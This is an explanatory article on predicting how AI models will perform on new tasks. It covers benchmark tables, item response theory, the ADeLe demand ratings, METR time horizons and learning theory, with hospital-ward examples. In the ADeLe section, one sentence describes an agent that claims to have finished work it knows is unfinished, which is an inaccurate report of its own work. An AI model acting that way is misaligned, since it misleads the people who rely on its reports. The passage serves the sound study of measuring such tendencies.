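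The two results are compatible. Using three numbers also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the whole set contains information that a single score misses. The economic benchmarks contain some of that information, but they don't measure a separate ability for paid work. For an employer, this mostly supports predicting from other tests, provided the forecast uses several scores rather than one overall ranking.

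Much of the common factor may reflect when the models were released, though, since release date accounted for about half of its variation. Newer models are better at almost everything, and that alone makes scores on any two benchmarks rise together. The agreement between benchmarks is therefore more useful for comparing a 2026 model with a 2024 one than for choosing between two models from the same month. A substantial common factor remained after Zhu adjusted for release date, although its share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

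### A new kind of task

In all these methods, other models have already taken the test in question. BenchPress includes a benchmark only if at least eight models have scores on it. Zhu's predictive test hid an economic benchmark's scores for a fifth of the configurations at a time and learned from the rest. It also used scores on the other three economic benchmarks as inputs. Zhu notes that withholding all four together would be a sharper test, but the study did not run it. That test would be closer to the situation of someone with a new kind of task.

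There is reason to expect larger errors in that position. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that their second factor partly reflects how much a model trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains. Developers train for the tests that everyone reports, so scores on those tests may rise together for a reason that doesn't apply to a nurse's shift summary. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't claim that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary, and they accept that running a benchmark can still show how a model performs on new kinds of data.

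Suppose a hospital has already tried models A and B from the small table on a ward, and staff found 30% of A's summaries and 60% of B's usable. The pattern then predicts that 0.5 × 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 60% of the new model's summaries will be usable. Two results aren't enough to check whether the ward fits the pattern, so the hospital could also try C, for which the pattern predicts 45%. If staff found only 10% of C's summaries usable, the hospital would have good reason to distrust the 60% prediction for the new model.

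By then, however, the hospital has run three trials and avoids only one. Filling in the table saves little testing for a buyer considering one tool for one ward. It saves much more for a developer that tests every version of a model on the same 40 benchmarks, or for a group of hospitals that pool their results, because each new system then needs only a few trials.

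## Predicting from the demands of a task and the abilities of a system

A table of scores describes a task only by how well models did at it, so it can't cover a task that no model has tried. Another approach is to rate how much of each ability the task demands, measure how much of each the system has, and compare the two. Because people can rate a task before any system attempts it, this approach could in principle work for entirely new kinds of task.

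### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The classic version of this idea is *item response theory*, which researchers in mental testing developed for exams. It places people and questions on the same scale. In a common form of the theory, the probability that a person or an AI system gets an item right is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the probability of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half whatever *a* is.

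Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. The gap between ability and difficulty is 1, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability of success is 1/1.22, or 82%. On an item with a difficulty of 3, the gap is −1 and the probability falls to 18%. If both items had a discrimination of only 0.5, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and we would learn much less about the model's ability from the results. Some versions of the formula set a minimum probability, because a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right.

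Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them from a table showing which systems solved which items. A computer searches for the values that make this table most probable. An item that only strong systems solve gets a high difficulty, and a system that solves difficult items gets a high ability. Each forecast depends only on the difference between the system's ability and the item's difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the forecasts.

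The resulting scales depend on the systems and items used to fit them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, object that such scales go out of date quickly because new AI models and benchmarks appear every few months, whereas human populations are much more stable. In their supplement, they mention two studies, done only a few months apart, that applied a related method, factor analysis, to language models. One found three underlying abilities and the other found one. The two factors that summarise a table of benchmark scores could change in the same way.

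A bigger problem for forecasters is that an item has no difficulty rating until some systems have attempted it, so standard item response theory can't predict how a model will do on a ward's first shift summary. One extension, the linear logistic test model, can cover new items because it calculates an item's difficulty from features such as the steps it requires, but it still gives each system only one ability score.

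### Rating the demands

Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Predictable artificial intelligence*, developed a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It still compares ability with difficulty, but it describes each item by 18 demands instead of a single difficulty. Anyone can rate these demands by reading the item.

The first step is to write a rubric for each demand. Eleven demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five are areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two are *atypicality*, which is how unusual the item is, and *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. A separate rating, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such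 as 75% for a question with four options.

In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may require level 4 in understanding other minds but only level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

Levels are intended to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A follow-up paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), instead calculates levels from people's actual success rates, using a language model to help adjust those rates to the world's population.

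In the second step, a language model applies the rubrics. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on all 18 demands. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items for each demand. Three of them rated each item, and they then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would score. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good, but by the usual formula, two raters who always differed by one level on this six-level scale would still score about 0.83. The ratings are therefore good enough to separate easy items from hard ones, but many could be off by a level.

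### From results to an ability profile

The third step is to run the system on all the items, which belong to 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues call these items the ADeLe battery. They ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on it, ranging from the old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%.

The fourth step is to draw a success curve for each demand, showing how often the model succeeds at each level. An item that requires only simple logic may also require advanced chemistry, so failing it is weak evidence that the model's logic is poor. For level 2 of logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues therefore use only items on which no other demand is above 2, and they do the same for every other demand and level. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is, in effect, the level at which it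 succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 solves only about half of the level 4 items used for that curve.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its accuracy on the 3,785 items used for that curve was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would push its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The curve uses only this model's results, so testing new models wouldn't change it. It still depends partly on the choice of items, because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement, the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery.

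The fifth step is to combine the 18 abilities into a profile and compare it with an item's demands. The method's 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, illustrates this with four abilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
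| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The system will probably fail, because the item demands much more of the second ability than the system has. A single overall score could easily hide this, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5. The comparison also suggests that the developer could help by improving the second ability, or the user by simplifying the part of the task that needs it. Improving the third ability further would not help.

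Profiles can also explain why a model scores very differently on benchmarks meant to test the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school problems) and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH (olympiad problems). Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while hard OlymMATH items demand about level 4 and sometimes 5.

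The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but Zhou and colleagues found that it mainly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details in a text. A hospital choosing a summary tool might find that more useful than a test of calculation, but would not learn this from the benchmark's name or average score.

### Training the predictor

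The last step is to train an assessor, the same kind of predictor that rejected GPT-3's likely failures in the data-wrangling experiment. Each model has its own assessor, whose only inputs are an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items by questions such as whether the logical demand is above 3.

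This assessor learns directly from the model's successes and failures which combinations of demands lead to failure, without using the ability profile. The preprint says that people can also predict success by comparing a profile with an item's demands, but that a trained assessor is the better option. The published accuracy figures are therefore evidence that the demand ratings are useful, but only indirect evidence that simply comparing abilities with demands works.

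Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that use an item's wording instead of its demands. One was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that they trained further to predict success. The other was a random forest given the average of the item's word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

They measured accuracy in two ways. The *AUROC* is the probability that an assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual success rates, so lower is better. The table shows the preprint's averages across the 15 models, which give more weight to more accurate models. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the calibration error.

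| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839, 0.011 | 0.840, 0.043 | 0.805, 0.032 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810, 0.022 | 0.788, 0.075 | 0.740, 0.047 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747, 0.037 | 0.692, 0.121 | 0.480, 0.114 |

The version in *Nature* reports the same results for the demand ratings, rounded to two decimal places. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than the trained language model did, but they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew when the researchers withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from training. The assessor that used word vectors did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned to associate success with words that had a different relationship to success there. Once GPT-4o had rated the items,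 training and testing an assessor on the demand ratings took about four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

An AUROC of 0.747 means that the assessor, given one item the model will get right and one it will get wrong, ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A hospital could use such forecasts to decide which requests need more checking, but they are not reliable enough for it to stop checking the rest.

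The averages also don't show that the demand ratings work less well for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are closer to the systems people use in 2026. On new benchmarks in the preprint, the ratings' AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but between 0.676 and 0.728 for the six reasoning models. For o1, the strongest model, it was 0.710, hardly better than the trained language model's 0.704. The demand ratings were still much better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095. On a new benchmark, they may therefore be better at predicting a strong model's average score than at predicting which items it will fail.

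Some summaries of the research make stronger claims. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct forecasts. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the profiles predict performance on "any tasks", but the researchers tested only tasks that resemble benchmark questions.

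### From the battery to a hospital ward

ADeLe avoids a trial in the new setting, but someone must first run the system on the test battery. A smaller version of the battery, with 6,179 items, gives nearly the same profiles. Each profile describes the system as it was configured for the test. The researchers ran the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that most deployed tools have) and set o1 to low reasoning effort. A hospital whose summary tool has its own instructions, search functions and settings would ideally run the whole tool on the battery, and repeat this after any major update.

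The items are mostly short text questions with answers that a computer can check. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that require long passages or have several valid answers, because they are hard to grade automatically. They later removed more than a quarter of the remaining items, including those with doubtful answer keys and those that two grading models could not clearly mark as right or wrong. This makes sense for a measuring instrument, since grading errors would obscure the pattern. But a nurse's shift summary is a long passage with many acceptable versions, so the results don't show whether demand ratings would predict how many summaries are usable.

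The method also depends on a language model to rate the demands. Ratings by another large model, DeepSeek-V3, led to forecasts about as good as those based on GPT-4o's ratings. Ratings by a much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, matched the human ratings less closely and led to somewhat worse forecasts. Rating a hospital's requests would be harder than rating exam questions, because the demands depend on the patient's record as well as the request. "Summarise the last shift" might require little medical knowledge for one patient and a great deal for another. The hospital would therefore have to rate a sample of requests together with their records.

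Part of the assessor's success comes from features that have little to do with intelligence. Zhou and colleagues trained another version that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, and it still predicted fairly well. Many items in existing benchmarks are evidently easy because a model may have seen something similar or can guess the answer, and many are hard because they combine a lot of small questions. An assessor that relies on the format of exam questions would be less accurate on a hospital ward, where the model doesn't have four options to choose from.

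The scales may also be too short for current models. The battery has very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models of 2024 still solved a substantial share of those. Zhou and colleagues estimated abilities above 5 by extending the curves, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. Models have become much better since o1, so they would fail few items in the present battery, and an assessor can't learn to predict failures from a record with hardly any. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder items and higher levels.

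Finally, the profile measures a system's abilities but not its tendencies. For example, an agent may be able to report that its work is unfinished but still claim to have finished it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe's ratings to try to measure such tendencies, which it calls propensities.

### What stays unpredictable

Zhou and colleagues distinguish the remaining errors that better measurement could remove from those it could not. They attribute much of the drop in forecast accuracy on new benchmarks to gaps in the battery, whose 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands. If the only items that combine advanced chemistry with a lot of reading come from one benchmark, an assessor trained without that benchmark has no examples of the combination. They think a more varied battery could make forecasts for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar tasks.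 This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it. A new kind of work might also require an ability that has no rubric.

Other errors come from chance. If a model picks at random among four answers, the best possible forecast is a 25% chance of a correct answer, with an expected Brier score of about 0.19. Many language models also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, even at settings meant to prevent this. Small changes in a question's wording can change the model's answer without changing the demand ratings. A model may also solve a difficult item because it memorised the answer during training, and the atypicality rating captures this only roughly.

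Mistakes in grading and in the demand ratings make even a good assessor look worse. If a grader wrongly marks a correct answer as a failure, the assessor loses points for predicting success. Zhou and colleagues therefore believe their results understate how predictable the models are. They expect forecasts to improve as language models become better raters and graders. However, better ratings will not remove the randomness in a model's answers.

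### Human time as a single demand

METR uses a much simpler scale, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, regardless of how long the model takes. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measures this. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and typically has about four engineers attempt each one under the same conditions as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. It then fits this formula to each model's results:

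ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are constants. This is item response theory with a difficulty that researchers can measure by timing people. The difficulty is log₂ *t*, the discrimination is β, and the ability is the logarithm of the time horizon. Each doubling of a task's length reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount.

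Measuring a task by how long it takes a person has two advantages over the usual scales. People can understand minutes and hours without knowing item response theory, and a manager can estimate how long a new task would take an employee without running an AI system on it. ADeLe's volume rating also measures human time, but it is only one of the 18 demands ADeLe rates. METR's method assumes that time can stand in for the other 17, which is more reasonable for a collection of similar software tasks than for work in general.

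A time horizon describes a model's average performance over METR's collection of tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. It might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord's *constant-failure-rate* formula is even simpler. It assumes that a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If it gets through two hours of work half the time, it gets through four hours a quarter of the time and six hours an eighth of the time. For a task of length *t* and a system with a time horizon of *T*, this gives

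success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

If the 50% horizon *T* is two hours, a 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, and the probability of success is 0.5^0.25, or 84%. An eight-hour task is four times the horizon, so the probability is 0.5⁴, or 6%. The probability reaches 99% only for tasks that a person could finish in less than two minutes.

METR's formula makes different predictions for long tasks. The table compares the two for a system with a two-hour horizon, with β chosen so that they agree on the 30-minute task.

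| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 32 hours | 0.0015% | 3% |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart with tasks of up to two hours. For a 32-hour task, one predicts about one success in 30 attempts and the other about one in 65,000. Forecasts of long tasks from short ones therefore depend on which curve is more accurate, and the current evidence is mixed.

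Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the constant-failure-rate pattern on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by programming. The data covered 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. If the pattern holds, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in a straight line as the time humans need to solve a problem increases. Holmes and Schmitt grouped problems with similar human times. For the 22 configurations with the most data, a straight line typically explained 92% of the variation between groups.

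Holmes and Schmitt call this moderate support. Grouping the problems averages out many of the differences between them, so forecasts for individual problems would be less accurate. The human times are also rough, because the website measures them from a problem's publication rather than from when a person starts work. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used only the five fastest solvers of each problem. They also note that many Project Euler problems depend on one good idea. Success on such problems may decline smoothly with human time for reasons other than accumulating mistakes.

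Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for the models rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version did.

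They did not test the constant-failure-rate formula, but a flat stretch is hard to reconcile with it. For a model with a ten-minute horizon, the formula predicts 87% success on 2-minute tasks and 12.5% on 30-minute tasks. But if tasks of both lengths are about equally difficult for the model, its success rates should be similar. The flat stretch may be peculiar to METR's collection, which has far fewer tasks than ADeLe has items.

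Mixing different kinds of task can also hide a constant failure rate. Suppose a company's jobs are split evenly between two kinds, and a system has a one-hour horizon on one kind and an eight-hour horizon on the other. Even if the constant-failure-rate formula is exactly right for each kind, the system will complete 55% of all two-hour jobs and 25% of all eight-hour jobs. A forecaster who treated the jobs as one kind with a horizon of about two hours would predict only 6% for the eight-hour jobs. The probability of success on an individual eight-hour job would be either 50% or 0.4%, and the forecaster could not tell which just from how long the job takes a human.

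## Predicting from a theory of how networks learn

Predictions based on benchmark scores, demand ratings and time horizons all rely on a record of what some system has done. With a theory of learning, researchers could instead predict what a trained network can do from its design, data and training method. Only parts of such a theory exist, but researchers have used a few of them to predict correctly where language models fail.

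### Guarantees from the number of examples

The oldest results of this kind are *generalisation bounds*, which limit how often a trained model will be wrong on new cases from the same source as its training examples. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove several for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. One of them, slightly simplified, concerns a model with *B* parameters, each of which can take *V* values, that gets all *N* of its training examples right. With probability at least 1 − δ, it will be wrong on less than a share ε of new cases if

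*N* ≥ (1/ε) × (*B* ln *V* + ln(1/δ))

To prove the formula, consider a model that is wrong on a share ε of cases or more. It gets *N* independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−ε*N*). There are *V*ᴮ possible models, so the probability that at least one such model gets all *N* right is at most *V*ᴮ × e^(−ε*N*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *N* gives the formula. The first term is the number of extra examples needed because the model is chosen after seeing them. With only one possible model that term would vanish, and a δ of 5% would give *N* = 3/ε, the rule of three.

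For large networks, the formula requires an impractical number of examples. A parameter stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, so ln *V* is about 11.1. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, a network with 1,000 parameters needs about 1.1 million examples, and one with a billion parameters needs about 1.1 trillion. With 100 million examples, the formula guarantees only that the larger network's error rate is below about 11,000%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*, because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

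More careful calculation would not make an error bound useful if the bound depends only on the size of the network and the number of training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. The same kinds of network did well on new pictures when trained with the correct labels. The bound must be the same in both cases, so it has to be loose enough to allow for chance performance even when the labels are correct.

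More recent bounds depend on how far the trained network can be compressed. If a billion parameters fit into a million bits, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such networks, and the same argument needs about 69 million examples instead of 1.1 trillion. A network that has memorised millions of random labels can't be compressed this far, so the bound can distinguish the two cases. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to obtain the first meaningful bounds for pretrained language models, with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, but such severe compression made the models write poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts every token as evidence rather than every document, so it needs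 less compression. Its bounds cover models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

Henry and colleagues offer another reason large networks can do better than the classical formula suggests. They imagine a learner that picks at random among the parameter settings that fit the examples. A simple rule corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so the learner will probably pick a simple rule if one fits. If a network 1,000 units wide is learning something a network 10 units wide could do, the main term in the bound grows with 1,000 × 10 instead of 1,000 × 1,000.

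These advances help little with a new setting. The bounds for language models limit the error in predicting the next token, and a bound counts as meaningful if it is merely better than random guessing. The bounds also assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which a hospital can't assume about a ward where nobody has used the tool.

### Learning mechanics

Bounds protect against the worst case, while physicists usually want to know what typically happens. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of the second kind is emerging and propose calling it *learning mechanics*. They have five lines of evidence:

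- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A network with no nonlinear steps, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
- Networks often become easier to analyse as their width or depth approaches infinity.
- A few overall quantities follow simple laws, including the scaling laws for loss.
- Theorists can disentangle some of the settings that developers choose for training, such as the learning rate.
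- Networks with different designs and data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common explanation.

A case simple enough to solve exactly can give a numerical prediction, such as how sharply the loss can curve before training at a given learning rate becomes unstable. If the loss depends on a single weight *w* and equals ½λ*w*², its graph is a bowl, and λ measures how sharply it curves. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, λ*w*, from the weight, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5, then 0.25, and approaches 0, the bottom of the bowl. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so the weight moves to −1.5, then 2.25, and gets further from 0 with each step. The boundary is λ = 2/η, or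 20 in this example.

A real network's loss is far more complicated, but researchers can measure its *sharpness*, the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. Simon and colleagues describe experiments with three network designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. At each learning rate η, sharpness rose during training to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. Anyone who knows the learning rate can therefore predict where sharpness will settle without fitting a curve to earlier runs.

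Part of the explanation came after the experiments. If the loss were simply a bowl, training would fail once sharpness passed the boundary. Theorists showed that in a real network the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings sharpness back down. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The experiments also used all the training data at every step. Developers train large models on small batches with more elaborate methods, for which the theory is less complete.

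Simon and colleagues reply to sceptics that the lack of a theory after decades of work does not show that one is impossible, because deep learning's practical success is recent and other major sciences also took decades. They add that researchers can measure every weight and repeat experiments easily. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden, and a useful theory would leave out most of the detail. That last point is also a reasonable answer to Worden, who expected any exact theory to be as large as the network.

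Other sceptics point out that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that closing this gap will take considerable time, and for now they hope for useful theories of separate parts. Some suggest that researchers need a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that they need both. They also expect people and AI to make the breakthroughs together, rather than AI solving the problem first, though a forecaster could use the theory whoever found it.

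The most important objection for forecasting is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues respond that researchers can study networks at the level of physics, biology or psychology, and they accept that learning mechanics, the physics-level approach, is furthest from psychology. It is meant to explain averages over many weights and examples, such as loss and sharpness, rather than success in a particular workplace. No theory can yet reliably derive even how quickly loss will fall as realistic networks grow, so developers still have to fit that curve to data.

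### Failures that follow from predicting the next word

Some researchers predict a model's behavior from its training objective rather than from the mechanics of training. Biologists reason similarly when they expect a bird that buries thousands of seeds to have a good spatial memory. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

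Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

where the second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. Suppose that a model is decoding a message and the coded letters fit the right sentence ten times better than they fit a wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the right one wins by ten to one. If the wrong sentence is 50 times more common, it wins by five to one. A perfect decoder would give the wrong sentence no chance at all, but a trained network is rarely that certain, so the commonness of the answer affects the result. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network actually does this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as though it did.

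They tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. One used *rot-13*, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet and that people use in online forums to hide spoilers. The probable answers were sentences from a news site. For the improbable ones, the researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the result, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4's accuracy varied as they had predicted:

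| Task | What varied | More probable or common | Less probable or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues had also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less than the probability of the answer, and overall it did. The wrong answers fit the explanation too. Given a message in a rarer cipher that decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 replied, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent and plausible but has little connection to the message.

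The theory predicts which of two cases will be harder, but not the specific figures of 51% and 13%. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected the models to struggle, so the gaps don't show how much probability matters in everyday work. Still, few people would have guessed from GPT-4's exam results that it would decode one sentence and fail on another in the same cipher.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did much better overall but had the same weakness. Its accuracy in decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

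Whether a task was common or rare now seemed to matter much less. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But near-perfect scores leave no room for a difference, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. *CipherBank* (2025) similarly reports that models generally deciphered familiar writing, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than the kind of private data that people encrypt.

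### Programs that a transformer can learn

The transformer's design also leads to predictions about *length generalisation*, which means handling inputs longer than any in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (not the group behind ADeLe) noticed that transformers manage this on some simple tasks and fail completely on others. To explain the difference, they used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do easily. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows almost no arithmetic on positions in the text.

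They conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer could do the task at every length.
2. Somebody can write the solution as a short RASP-L program.
3. The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

For example, a model copying the letters *k d w p* that has just written *d* can find *d* in the original and write the letter after it. A short program can do this at any length. The method doesn't work for *a b a a b*, because *a* occurs three times. The model must instead keep track of its exact position, which RASP-L doesn't allow.

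Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks. The models handled longer inputs well on the four tasks with short programs, which were counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying without repeats. For example, models that had learned to count in sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. The models did not handle longer inputs well on the other three tasks, which were copying with repeats, addition, and *parity* (deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

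In a more convincing test, the researchers rewrote the tasks so that a short program could solve them. For parity, they labelled the positions and had the model write down a running result after each 1. For addition, they labelled the positions again and had the model write the last digit first, so that it could carry as it went. Most models then solved problems of length 50 perfectly after training on lengths up to about 40. But writing out intermediate steps made a model worse at finding the most frequent symbol, because no short program could produce those steps.

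One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a more precisely defined language, C-RASP. They proved that no C-RASP program can decide parity or copy arbitrary strings. They also proved that, for any task with a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will eventually extend to longer inputs. This learner fits every possible input up to half the maximum length and chooses nearly the simplest network that does so.

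They then trained real transformers to recognise 17 *regular languages*, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, the transformers succeeded at lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the other four. One of those four seems trivial to a person, because it only requires checking that the last letter other than *e* is *b*. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500.

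For simple patterns, this theory predicts success and failure very well before a model is trained. It is less helpful for predicting how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on 15-digit sums couldn't add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. But training on 30-digit sums was enough for 60-digit ones. The 30-digit result also shows that models may sometimes handle longer inputs even when a task has no short program, which Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out.

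Yang and colleagues proved that no procedure can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program for all transformers with two or more layers. That length has a limit for transformers that calculate with fixed precision, as real hardware does, but the limit grows exponentially with the program's size. Henry and colleagues found that extra examples are a poor substitute for longer ones. Below a certain length, their theory gives no guarantee however many examples there are. If that length is 20 symbols and the alphabet has two letters, training on strings of exactly 20 symbols can require about a million times as many examples as training on much longer strings.

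Unlike these small transformers, large language models have already learned from a very wide variety of text. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that the theory fit only partly. The models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly even when symbols repeated, which should be hard according to the theory. They were bad at finding what followed the first occurrence of a symbol, which should be easy. They were also better at copying forwards than backwards, a difference the theory doesn't predict.

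The predicted weakness came back in longer texts. When the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, nearly every mistake began at a token that had more than one continuation in the original. The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-2, further on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens. At lengths of 101 to 200 tokens, it stayed perfect on every task with a program and got worse on every task without one. Training a model on one task may therefore bring back a pattern that general training can hide.

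### From training to today's systems

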